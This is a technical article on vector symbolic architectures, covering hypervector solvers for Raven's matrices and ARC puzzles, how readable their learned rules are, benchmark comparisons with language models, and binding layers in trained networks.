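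In plain random projection, the vectors mⱼ act as a codebook, and a dot product with one of them gives that feature's value plus crosstalk from the other features. Taking the sign of each entry removes the overall scale. After this step, with 617 features of similar size and vectors of 10,000 entries, the reading for one feature of one example is only about three times as large as the noise.

The cosine prevents this kind of readout. Multiplying a random vector of angles by a feature's value is fractional power encoding, and adding the angles binds the features, so each example is a product of all its features. The cosine keeps only part of that product. To isolate one feature, a reader would have to know all the others already or solve for every feature at once. With 21 features and 21 levels each, there are about 6 × 10²⁷ combinations, and a class vector adds up many such products.

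The same mixing can make a classifier more capable. The cosine encoder's score compares whole combinations of values, so it can express a rule such as "high blood pressure or high pulse, but not both", which a score that adds up a separate contribution from each feature cannot. To explain the encoder's decisions, people have to alter the inputs and watch the output, as LIME does, and this also works for an ordinary neural network.

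## Solving Raven's matrices with vector algebra

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a wordless intelligence test that the British psychologist John Raven published in 1938. Each puzzle is a grid of drawings with the last one missing, and the test-taker must work out the pattern and pick the missing drawing from several candidates. The test suits vector symbolic systems because each drawing, or panel, is a set of roles such as shape, size and colour, each with a filler, and the patterns are relations between the fillers.

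### The puzzles

AI researchers mostly use computer-generated versions of Raven's matrices with a three-by-three grid and eight candidate answers, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. The best known are RAVEN, from 2019, and I-RAVEN, from 2021. Each has 70,000 puzzles in seven layouts, which range from one object in the centre of each panel to a grid of up to nine objects. Each attribute follows one of four rules along the rows. The table shows the four rules, using numbers for the values of one attribute.

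| Rule | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: the value stays the same | 4, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 7 | 2, 2, ? | 2 |
| Progression: it rises or falls by 1 or 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, ? | 5 |
| Arithmetic: the third value is the sum or difference of the others | 3, 2, 5 | 1, 6, 7 | 4, 4, ? | 8 |
| Distribute three: the same three values shift along by one place | 3, 6, 4 | 6, 4, 3 | 4, 3, ? | 6 |

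A puzzle usually mixes rules, so the shapes might stay constant while the colours follow arithmetic.

*I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) explains a flaw in the original RAVEN. Each wrong candidate differs from the right answer in one attribute, so a solver can find the answer without looking at the grid by taking the most common value of each attribute among the candidates. I-RAVEN balances the candidates to prevent this. The deep network CoPINet scores 91.4% on RAVEN but only 46.1% on I-RAVEN, according to figures collected in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

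### From averaged steps to learned rules

In 2011, Daniel Rasmussen and Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo built a solver that infers a transformation afresh for each puzzle. It encodes every panel as a hypervector, then unbinds each panel from the next one in its row to get a vector for the change between them. With ÷ for unbinding, the method is

T = average of (next panel ÷ panel)

missing panel ≈ last known panel × T

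Averaging keeps what the changes have in common and turns the rest into noise. In the progression above, every change is +1, so the average is a clean code for +1. In the arithmetic row 3, 2, 5, the changes are −1 and +3, and no single transformation covers both.

Eliasmith's group used the same idea in Spaun (2012), a brain model with 2.5 million simulated neurons. Spaun takes images of digits as input, writes its answers with a simulated arm and performs eight tasks, one of which is completing matrices of digits. Its designers trained the visual part on handwritten digits and specified most of the rest, including the procedure for inferring a transformation.

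IBM's neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA), from 2023, combines a trained image network with hand-written rules. The network turns each panel into a hypervector, and NVSA compares this with a codebook to get a probability for each attribute value. The reasoning part encodes those probabilities as hypervectors, tests each rule's vector formula on the complete rows, and uses the results to fill in the last row.

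The next step was to learn the rules. *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness (ARLC), which starts from a general formula with empty slots and learns during training what to put in them. Abduction means inferring a rule that would explain what is known. ARLC improves on Learn-VRF, an earlier system from the same group. Sun and colleagues' system, Rel-SAR, learns to read pictures and to set the numbers in two hand-written formulas, one for numerical rules and one for logical rules.

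| System | Source of the attributes | Source of the rules | Accuracy on I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVSA | Trained image network | Hand-written | 88.1% (99.0% if trained with attribute labels) |
| Learn-VRF | Supplied with the puzzle | Learned separately for each row | 79.5% |
| ARLC | Supplied with the puzzle | Learned once for all rows | 92.4% |
| Rel-SAR | Trained image network | Hand-written formulas with learned settings | 98.0% (98.1% if trained with attribute labels) |

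ARLC scored 92.4% when given the exact attributes, while NVSA scored 88.1% when it inferred them from pictures after training without attribute labels. Camposampiero and colleagues present ARLC's score as an improvement, but NVSA scores higher than ARLC when trained with those labels.

These systems are also not unusually accurate. According to Sun and colleagues, DRNet, an ordinary deep network trained on the same kind of puzzle, reaches 97.6% on I-RAVEN, about the same as Rel-SAR. Learned vector rules have a clearer advantage on combinations missing from training. When Camposampiero and colleagues held back some pairings of rule and attribute, such as arithmetic on colours, ARLC scored between 98.6% and 100% on them, while a small conventional network scored between 15% and 75%. ARLC uses the same set of rules for every attribute, so arithmetic learned from sizes works on colours without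 further training.

### One puzzle, step by step

ARLC's inventors give this puzzle as an example, with numbers for colours:

- Row 1: 9, 0, 9
- Row 2: 6, 3, 9
- Row 3: 3, 2, ?

ARLC encodes each number as a power of a base vector (fractional power encoding), so binding the vectors for two numbers gives the vector for their sum. The vectors are sparse block codes with four blocks of 256 entries. The table uses an invented base vector and gives the position of the 1 in each block, with positions wrapping around at 256.

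| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base vector | 37 | 101 | 150 | 222 |
| Code for 3 | 111 | 47 | 194 | 154 |
| Code for 2 | 74 | 202 | 44 | 188 |
| The two codes bound together | 185 | 249 | 238 | 86 |
| Code for 5 | 185 | 249 | 238 | 86 |

Every rule in ARLC has the same form, with twelve slots:

prediction = (slot 1 × … × slot 6) ÷ (slot 7 × … × slot 12)

A slot can hold one of the two known panels in the row, one of five panels from the other rows, or a neutral vector that stands for zero. During training, each slot holds a weighted mixture of these eight options, and ARLC learns the weights. With five rules, twelve slots per rule and eight weights per slot, ARLC learns 480 numbers in total.

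If slots 1 and 2 hold the incomplete row's two known panels and the other ten slots are neutral, the rule is "add the first two values". A reader can see this from the weights, provided training has put nearly all of each slot's weight on one option. The distribute-three rule adds the three values of another row and subtracts the two known values of the incomplete row.

ARLC tries all five rules on the first two rows, where the third value is given, and scores each rule by how similar its predictions are to the actual panels. Addition correctly predicts 9 for both rows. For the last row, it predicts 3 + 2 = 5.

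However, distribute three also fits. The second row adds up to 18, so the rule predicts 18 − 9 − 0 = 9 for the first row, and the same calculation also works for the second row. It predicts 18 − 3 − 2 = 13 for the last row. The two rules tie, although the rows do not contain the same three values.

Camposampiero and colleagues doubled the number of slots in Learn-VRF's formula from six to twelve so that a rule could include a check. In a true distribute-three grid, the first column has the same total as each row, so the longer rule adds the difference between those totals to its prediction. If the difference isn't zero, the prediction is wrong and the rule scores worse. The check can't settle this puzzle, although they present it as one that it can, because the first column also adds up to 18 (9 + 6 + 3). If the last row began with 4, the column would add up to 19. The longer rule would then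 predict 8 instead of 9 in both complete rows, and addition would score better.

ARLC's final answer is a blend of all five predictions, weighted by their scores. In a tie, the codes for 5 and 13 get equal weight. ARLC may still choose correctly, since I-RAVEN's colours only go up to 9 and no candidate has colour 13. Under the published formula, a rule that fits both rows perfectly gets about 65% of the weight if the other four don't fit at all. Naming that rule usually explains the answer, but it leaves out about a third of what went into the vector.

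Reading ARLC's weights gives better evidence than decoding a vector from an ordinary network, because ARLC computes its answer from those weights. Changing a weight therefore changes the answer predictably. The meaning of the attributes is also certain, but only because the dataset supplies them.

ARLC cannot learn some position rules. In layouts with several objects, an arithmetic rule might put an object in the third panel wherever either of the first two panels has one. This requires a logical "or" at each place in the grid, but ARLC's slots hold codes for whole panels. Accuracy is 98% or higher in the four layouts without such rules, but only 80% to 89% in the other three.

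### Adding values that are uncertain

An image network may not be sure which colour it sees. Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, show how ARLC can keep several possibilities in one vector. Suppose the first panel in the last row has colour 3 with a probability of 70% and colour 4 with a probability of 30%. With z as the base vector, its code is 0.7 z³ + 0.3 z⁴. Binding it to the code for 2 gives

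(0.7 z³ + 0.3 z⁴) × z² = 0.7 z⁵ + 0.3 z⁶

A single binding adds 2 to both possibilities and keeps their probabilities. If the second panel is uncertain too, with an 80% chance of 2 and a 20% chance of 1, the result is

(0.7 z³ + 0.3 z⁴) × (0.8 z² + 0.2 z) = 0.14 z⁴ + 0.62 z⁵ + 0.24 z⁶

These probabilities for the sum are correct if the two uncertainties are independent. The dot product of the result with the code for 5, suitably scaled, gives 0.62 plus any crosstalk. For nine panels with three possible values each, eight bindings cover all 19,683 combinations.

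The same calculation shows that uncertainty spreads as more values go into a sum, so the right total gets a smaller share of the vector. If each of nine values has a 75% chance of being right, there is only about an 8% chance that all of them are.

### Formulas with adjustable powers

Rel-SAR's formula for numerical rules raises the code for each panel in a row to some power and binds the results:

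result = panel 1ᵃ × panel 2ᵇ × panel 3ᶜ

A rule is a choice of powers that gives the same result in every row. For addition, the powers are −1, −1 and 1. In the colour puzzle, the first row gives −9 − 0 + 9 = 0 and the second gives −6 − 3 + 9 = 0. The third row must also give 0, so the missing value is 5. Powers of 1, 1 and 1 express the "distribute three" rule, because every row then has the same total.

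Sun and colleagues also gave Rel-SAR special vectors for position. One kind repeats after a full circuit of the grid, so it can represent objects that move off one end and return at the other. Another kind represents true and false, so a second formula can express the logical rules that ARLC cannot learn. When both systems receive the exact attributes, Rel-SAR scores 99.2% on I-RAVEN and ARLC scores 92.4%.

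A trained five-layer network predicts the powers from the known panels, and Rel-SAR checks that they fit the known rows. The powers show how Rel-SAR gets from the panels to its answer, but not why the network produced them. The 98.0% result from pictures also depends on training with the dataset's labels for the rule that each attribute followed, although Rel-SAR used no labels for the attributes themselves.

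The image network can also produce a readable but false record. When Sun and colleagues trained it on two-by-two grids with only one object per panel, its output always listed one object for panels that had more. Training on panels with up to two objects fixed this for two-by-two grids, while the fix for three-by-three grids required training on panels with up to three.

### A harder test and two language models

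Language models usually do badly when shown the puzzles as pictures, so researchers give them the attributes as text. On the I-RAVEN puzzles with one object per panel, Hersche and colleagues got GPT-4 to 93.2% accuracy and Llama 3 70B to 85.0%. GPT-4 was almost perfect on three of the rules but found only 73.6% of the values that followed the arithmetic rule.

They then created I-RAVEN-X, which has ten columns and can use values up to 1,000. In an arithmetic row, either the first or the last value is the sum of the other nine. GPT-4's overall accuracy fell to 76.6%, and its arithmetic accuracy to 8.4%. ARLC needed more slots for the longer rows, but only a larger codebook for the larger values. After training on values up to 50, it scored 90.6% on values up to 1,000. A version with hand-written slot assignments scored 99.7%. Both versions used the same algebra, so the difference came from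 the learned assignments.

Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, made the test harder again to imitate imperfect vision. They added up to ten distracting attributes with random values. They also blurred the real values, giving the true one a probability somewhere between 51% and 100% and dividing the rest between its two neighbours. The new version of ARLC pays less attention to attributes that fit no rule. It measures how evenly the five rules share the probability for an attribute, using the entropy

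H = −Σ p log p

and divides the attribute's score by H. If all five rules are equally likely, H is 1.61. If one has 96% and the others 1% each, H is 0.22, and the attribute counts about seven times as much.

The researchers compared ARLC with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, two models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The figures in brackets are ARLC's averages over several training runs.

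| Test | ARLC | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 98.6% (98.4%) | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| I-RAVEN-X, values up to 1,000 | 98.3% (93.2%) | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| With ten distracting attributes | 98.8% (92.6%) | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| With blurred values | 85.3% (83.9%) | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| With both | 88.0% (82.9%) | 17.0% | 23.2% |

On the hardest version, the language models scored close to the 12.5% expected from guessing, while ARLC's best run got 88.0%. ARLC's average accuracy fell about 16 points from its I-RAVEN level, compared with about 11 for the best run, but it was still far above the language models' scores.

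### What the gap measures

Either difficulty alone lowered the language models' scores by 5 to 20 points. If the two effects had simply combined, o3-mini would have scored about 65% and R1 about 59%. The collapse must have come from an interaction between the two difficulties.

Longer prompts may themselves have impaired the models' reasoning, as Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge. A plain I-RAVEN-X puzzle contains 111 numbers, including the candidate answers, while one with ten distracting attributes and blurred values contains more than 1,000.

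The token limit may also have hurt o3-mini. It could use up to 25,000 tokens per puzzle and averaged about 18,500 on the hardest version, so some attempts probably ran out. The scoring program recorded a missing answer as if the model had chosen the first candidate. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini averaged about 53,600 tokens and reached 31.0%. The limit therefore explains at most some of the drop, and it does not explain R1's result, since R1 averaged only about 7,100 tokens.

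ARLC also had a much easier version of the task. It received each attribute separately, had a formula suited to the four rules, and trained on similar puzzles, while the language models got no examples and had to read all the attributes in one prompt. Such differences can matter a lot. In Hersche and colleagues' experiments on I-RAVEN, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 56.0% with a single prompt that listed the candidates to 93.2% with a separate question for each attribute, no candidates and a majority vote over seven attempts. Camposampiero and colleagues chose the combined prompt for o3-mini and R1 because separate questions would have made the distracting attributes trivial to ignore, but ARLC had that separation built in.

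The blurred values are a weak test of reasoning under uncertainty. The true value always has a probability above 50%, so a solver can keep the most likely value, discard the other two and recover the original puzzle exactly. The *I-RAVEN-X* paper concludes that the language models cannot explore several probabilistic outcomes at the same time, but this test does not require them to. ARLC carries all three possibilities through its calculation, and its accuracy falls as a result. A clean-up step on each value at the start would have restored the original puzzle. To show that superposition helps, a test would need cases where the most likely value is wrong and the other panels reveal the mistake.

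Camposampiero and colleagues report that the reasoning models averaged 63.0% on arithmetic in I-RAVEN-X, against 4.4% for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but the two groups were tested differently. GPT-4 and Llama 3 had to produce the missing number, while the reasoning models chose from eight candidates. In the published examples, each attribute has only two values among the eight candidates, so a guess is right half the time. Compared with that 50% baseline, 63.0% is modest, and the 41.1% and 45.3% that o3-mini and R1 scored on the hardest version are no better than guessing.

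The experiment also doesn't include a conventional program for comparison. Once the attributes are available as numbers, ordinary code can try the four rules on each attribute, ignore any attribute that fits none of them, and fill in the missing values. Such a program should do at least as well as ARLC on these puzzles and would be just as readable, so the accuracy figures are little evidence for hypervectors themselves. Hypervectors do let training find the rules by gradually adjusting the slots, and the same algebra accepts probabilities from an image network.

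The results support a narrower claim, that a small system built for these rules and supplied with the attributes is much more reliable on long and noisy versions than two general models from early 2025 that had to find everything in one prompt. Camposampiero and colleagues note that, unlike language models, such systems cannot move to new kinds of problem.

### Newer models on similar puzzles

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two sets of Raven-type puzzles. One set had 140 picture puzzles from RAVEN. The other had 200 text puzzles in which each cell is a short string of characters and the rules concern features such as the string's length, alphabetical order or number of vowels.

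On the text puzzles with eight candidate answers, GPT-5 scored 54.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% and Grok 4 Fast scored 69.0%. Nine people who tried a sample of these puzzles averaged 43.0%. When the models had to write the missing string instead of choosing it, GPT-5's score rose to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's to 55.5%. The people averaged 44.4%.

The pattern reversed with pictures, where people average 81.4% on RAVEN, far above their score on the strings, while the models generally did worse than on text. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the format causes most of the gap between the top models and people.

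None of these scores can be compared with ARLC's. The strings follow different rules from I-RAVEN's, and ARLC has no codes for vowels or alphabetical order. The pictures come from the original RAVEN, where a model can find the answer by looking only at the candidates. The study does add to the doubts about o3-mini's low score. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast used up their output limits on these puzzles and did worse, so the researchers had to turn it off.

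## Solving ARC puzzles with readable object vectors

The Raven's solver ARLC received ready-made attributes and had formulas suited to four known rules. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, provides neither attributes nor a known set of rules. Each puzzle, or task, usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence) and has three versions.

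Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe what they believe is the first vector symbolic solver for ARC puzzles. Its scores are low, but some of the rules it learns can be drawn as pictures.

### Drawing the answer instead of choosing it

Unlike the Raven's puzzles, ARC has no candidate answers to choose from, and a solver must get every cell of the output grid right. A typical grid has about ten rows and ten columns, and each cell can have any of ten colours, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers even if the solver knows the right size.

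ARLC could also blend the predictions of several rules, because the result only had to be closer to the correct panel than to the seven other candidates. An ARC solver has no candidates to choose from, so it must turn its prediction into exact cells.

The rules are also far more varied, because every ARC task has its own. Even what counts as an object changes from task to task, since cells that move as a unit in one puzzle may have to be split up in another. People manage this well. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the benchmark.

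### From cells to objects

Joffe and Eliasmith's solver uses circular convolution and vectors of 4,096 entries. It describes each object with three vectors:

- **Colour** is one of ten unrelated vectors.
- **Centre** is a fractional power code for the object's midpoint, blurred so that nearby centres partly match.
- **Shape** is the sum of the position codes of all the object's cells, measured from its own centre and scaled to a length of 1.

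A shape therefore has the same vector wherever it is on the grid. If the codes for different cells are unrelated, two shapes with a and b cells, n of them shared, have a cosine of

n / √(ab)

The solver has six definitions of an object, such as "connected cells of the same colour" or "all cells of the same colour, connected or not". It also has eleven operations, including recolouring an object, moving it, filling it in and drawing a new one. Joffe and Eliasmith wrote all of these by hand.

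Similarity between vectors decides what the solver tries first:

1. It encodes the grids under all six definitions and ranks them. A definition does well if it gives few objects and if each object in an output grid closely resembles just one object in the input grid.
2. It pairs each output object with the input object most similar to it.
3. It compares the pair's colour, centre and shape, and tries only operations that change the least similar of the three.

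In task a61f2674, the input grids contain grey bars of different heights, and the rule is to colour the shortest red and the tallest blue. The solver pairs a blue bar in an output grid with the grey bar that has the same centre and shape. Only their colours differ, so it looks for an operation that changes colour.

### Choosing the simplest actions

Several actions can usually explain the same output object. In another task, a61ba2ce, four corner-shaped pieces come together to form a hollow square. In the first pair of grids, it is correct to say either that the red piece moved by (5.5, −1.5) or that it moved to the point (1, 1).

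The solver lists the possible actions for every output object in every pair, then looks for the collection with the lowest total penalty that includes at least one action from each list. Mathematicians call this a minimum hitting set. Each new operation or setting for an operation adds to the penalty. Moving by (5.5, −1.5) explains only one of the eight output objects, while moving to (1, 1) explains two, because the upper right piece ends up there in both pairs. Four destinations explain all eight objects, so the solver chooses those. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but Joffe and Eliasmith report that these cases take little time.

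The grey bars need only two actions, recolour to red and recolour to blue. These actions describe what happened in the examples, but they don't specify which bars to recolour in a new grid.

### A learned rule that can be drawn

A small neural network learns when each operation applies. It has a single layer, with one weight vector w of length 1, and it calculates

probability = σ(steepness × (w · s − threshold))

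Here s is the object's vector, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The solver applies the operation if the probability is above 50%.

For the bars, s is the shape vector alone. The solver chooses which properties to use by training the network on all but one pair, testing it on the remaining pair, and repeating this for each pair. Colour could not help because every input bar is grey.

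The weight vector w has the same form as a shape vector, so a reader can decode it the same way. The dot product of w with the code for each position gives a map of positive and negative values around the object's centre. Joffe and Eliasmith call this a prototype. The table shows an example with invented values, with 0 at the centre, −0.1 at the two cells beside it, and +0.2 at the two cells beyond those.

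| Height of bar | Sum of map values | Divided by the square root of the height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.18 |
| 9 | +0.4 | +0.13 |

With a threshold of −0.1, the solver recolours the bars of height 1 and 9. It leaves the bar of height 5 out of the new grid because it draws only objects that some rule applies to. The prototype that Joffe and Eliasmith show for this task has the same pattern. Short bars cover only the neutral centre, medium bars reach into a negative region, and tall bars reach as far as a positive one.

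This readout meets the tests of inspectability unusually well. A shape vector is only a sum of position codes, so the map's values at the object's cells add up to the network's whole score, apart from scaling. The solver acts directly on that score, so changing the map would change which bars it recolours.

The picture also shows that the solver has learned to recolour very short and very tall shapes, whereas a person would say the rule is to recolour the shortest and tallest bars in each grid. The network processes one bar at a time, so it cannot compare a bar with the others in its grid. If the shortest bar in a new grid were as tall as the medium bars in the examples, the solver would not recolour it. The map is clear enough to show a reader that "shortest or tallest" would be the wrong label for the prototype.

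### The harder part to read

A second network chooses the new colour. It has to turn a shape vector into a colour vector, so it uses a square matrix M instead of a single weight vector. With 4,096 entries per vector, M has about 16.8 million weights, compared with 4,096 for the network that decides whether to recolour. Joffe and Eliasmith consider these matrices less interpretable, though they can "sometimes" express them as prototypes too.

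They do this by finding the input that most strongly produces a chosen output. For red, the algebra is

red · (M s) = (Mᵀ red) · s

so Mᵀ red is a prototype that can be drawn like the first one. In the bar task, the prototype for red matches short bars and the one for blue matches tall bars.

There are only ten colours, so ten pictures cover every choice the network can make. A matrix that predicts a position is harder to summarise because each possible destination has its own picture. The solver avoids these matrices when it can. If an operation used the same setting in every example, the solver keeps that setting. If the setting always matched one of the object's properties, the solver copies that property.

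### Scores on ARC and simpler puzzles

The solver learns each task only from its examples, with no earlier training. In the table below, "Training" is the name of the easier public set. The middle column shows how often the solver's program reproduced all the example outputs, and the last column shows how often it also solved the new grids.

| Benchmark | Examples reproduced | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
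| ARC-AGI-1, training | 48.8% | 10.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation | 33.5% | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, training | 35.9% | 5.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Sort-of-ARC (move objects of one colour or shape by one cell) | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| 1D-ARC (grids with a single row) | 92.9% | 83.1% |
| MiniARC (five-by-five grids) | 55.0% | 13.4% |

In an earlier study, GPT-4 averaged about 42% on 1D-ARC when researchers prompted it directly. Joffe and Eliasmith say their solver needs a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computation.

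On the ARC-AGI-1 training set, the solver found a program that fitted the examples for nearly half the tasks, but only about 22% of those programs worked on the new grid. A program can fit the examples without capturing the rule because the drawing operation can produce any single-colour object anywhere. For instance, the solver has no operation for reflection, yet on the "Mirror" tasks of 1D-ARC it reproduced all the examples 90% of the time, while solving only 28% of the tasks.

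### Operations or vectors

Joffe and Eliasmith attribute the failures mainly to the fixed lists of operations and object definitions, which the solver cannot extend. It also cannot apply two operations in sequence to one object, use the same operation twice on it, compare objects, or recognise an object with more than one colour.

The 1D-ARC results cover 18 types of task, with 50 examples of each. By a rough count, the solver failed on 152 of these 900 tasks, and four types account for 141 of the failures.

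| Type of task | Failures out of 50 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 44 | No operation for reflection |
| Mirror | 36 | No operation for reflection |
| Recolour by size comparison | 34 | No comparison between objects |
| Padded fill | 27 | Unclear (it reproduced every example) |

At least 114 of the failures, or three quarters, come from what the designers left out. On the other 14 task types, the solver averaged 98.4%. It can also handle size when a task does not require a comparison, and it solved all 50 tasks that depend only on the size of each object.

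The solver's results on Sort-of-ARC show a weakness in the vectors themselves. It solved every task that depended on colour but only 89.0% of those that depended on shape. Joffe and Eliasmith explain that it may move U-shaped objects when the rule applies only to O-shaped ones. In a three-by-three square, an O has eight cells and a U has seven of the same eight, so by the formula above their cosine is 7/√56, or 0.94. Unless the examples include a U that stays still, the network is not trained to separate them. A program that tested whether two shapes were identical would not make this mistake, but it could not treat bars of slightly different heights as alike.

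It is harder to say how much the vectors contribute to the successes, because Joffe and Eliasmith did not test the same operations without them. Ordinary code could calculate the overlap between two shapes from lists of cells, and it could learn one weight for each position to produce the same kind of map. Position codes do allow partial matches between neighbouring cells and keep the vector length fixed for grids of any size. But the prototype is readable mainly because the network has one layer and receives whole objects, and neither requires hypervectors.

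*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a solver that uses no hypervectors or neural networks. It searches for short programs with the help of hand-written pattern detectors. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder benchmark, AlexNot scored 13.33% (16 of 120 tasks), while the vector solver scored zero. Case and Danger put its cost at $0.000035 per task and call its reasoning fully readable. The two solvers also differ in their operations and search, so the gap in scores does not measure the value of the vectors, but AlexNot's result does show that a readable solver can reach this level without them.

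### The benchmark a year later

Two of Joffe and Eliasmith's claims no longer hold: that ARC-AGI "remains unbeaten" and that the failures of language models pointed to intrinsic problems with systematic reasoning. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with figures from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on the latest competition. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

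| System | Date of score | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Joffe and Eliasmith's solver | November 2025 | 3.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

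The vector solver was scored on the public evaluation sets, so the tasks differ, but that cannot explain a gap of more than 90 points. The language models also had an enormous amount of training, while the vector solver learned only from the examples in each task, though its designers chose its operations to suit ARC.

Systems that run on limited hardware have improved almost as much. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $0.20 per task. Faisal reports that in the results released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. If that run covered 240 tasks, the number in the competition's hidden sets, each task took about 12 minutes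 of processor time.

ARC-AGI-3 costs far more to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, scored 99.9% in a full run that cost about $19,000. Human testers received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. In a similar run, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

While playing, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In the standard setup, the model carries only these notes from one move to the next. The provider's setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. At the same reasoning effort, this setup raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. The notes can be decoded but are incomplete, since the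 model plays much better when it can also keep information that outside readers can't see.

Frieder's agents come closer to the vector solver's kind of transparency on ARC-AGI-2. Built on an open language model, they write and test programs that transform the grids. Anyone can run such a program, change a line and see how the output changes. But a second stage inspects the solutions and revises the output grids, so the submitted answer may differ from the program's output. The program also does not show why the language model wrote it, whereas a reader can trace every step of the vector solver's search.

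## Vector symbolic operations inside trained networks and language models

Each learned decision in the ARC solver used only one layer. Most neural networks have many layers and learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Binding and superposition consist of multiplications and additions, so a network can contain them and still be trained by gradient descent. However, ordinary training does not force the vectors that pass through a binding step to match codebook entries.

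### Making binding trainable

In *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Ganesan, Gao and colleagues (2021) built circular convolution into networks that tag documents or products, choosing from as many as 670,000 labels. With Plate's original vectors, the networks did no better than random guessing.

The problem was unbinding. The exact inverse of circular convolution divides by the vector's Fourier coefficients, which measure the strength of each frequency in it, and a coefficient near zero produces a huge number. Plate's approximate inverse avoids the division but adds an error of its own. Ganesan and colleagues therefore rescale every coefficient before using a vector:

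new coefficient = coefficient / |coefficient|

After this projection, every coefficient has magnitude 1, so the approximate inverse becomes exact. The vector is then, in effect, a phase vector written in real numbers.

Each label has a fixed random vector, and the full description of a document is

target = present × (sum of its labels) + absent × (sum of all other labels)

where × is circular convolution. Training the network to reproduce this target failed completely, because, the researchers explain, the network tried to learn the noise. The earlier capacity calculation shows how much noise there is. With 31,000 labels and vectors of 3,000 entries, unbinding "present" gives each correct label a score of about 1, while the absent labels add crosstalk with a typical size of √(31,000/3,000), or 3.2. The training method that worked unbinds "present" from the network's output and rewards similarity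 to the correct labels. It also unbinds "absent" and penalises similarity to them.

The table shows how often the top-ranked label was correct for a simple network with two hidden layers.

| Data | Labels (approximate) | Ordinary output layer | Output layer with binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURLex-4K | 4,000 | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| Amazon-13K | 13,000 | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Wiki10-31K | 31,000 | 80.4% | 81.1% |
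| Delicious-200K | 200,000 | 21.8% | 44.9% |
| Amazon-670K | 670,000 | 34.6% | 19.9% |

The binding layer was usually somewhat worse on rare labels. On the largest dataset it had 99.55% fewer weights than the ordinary layer and trained 6.3 times as fast.

Ganesan and colleagues suspect that 670,000 label vectors are too many to tell apart. Frady and colleagues' capacity rule suggests otherwise, since vectors with about 350 entries are enough to pick five random symbols out of 670,000 with a 1% error rate. Another possible cause is that the binding layer had about 1.5 million weights, while the ordinary layer, which had a separate set of weights for every label, had 343 million.

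In this case, the codebook was still usable after training. Training the label vectors along with the network made almost no difference, so a designer can keep them fixed and readable. But unbinding recovers only the labels that the network was trained to output, which an ordinary output layer also provides. The two hidden layers have no codebook, and the researchers did not decode them.

### Attention with a single summed memory

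In a standard transformer, attention compares every token's query vector with every token's key, so a text of T tokens needs about T² comparisons. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations*, replaced this step with binding in a network they call the Hrrformer. It works as follows, with ÷ for unbinding:

1. It binds each token's key to its value and adds all the pairs: memory = Σ keyᵢ × valueᵢ.
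2. For each token, it unbinds the query to get an estimate: estimateₜ = memory ÷ queryₜ.
3. It takes the cosine between this estimate and the token's actual value.
4. A softmax function turns the cosines into positive weights that add up to 1.
5. The output for each token is its own value multiplied by its weight.

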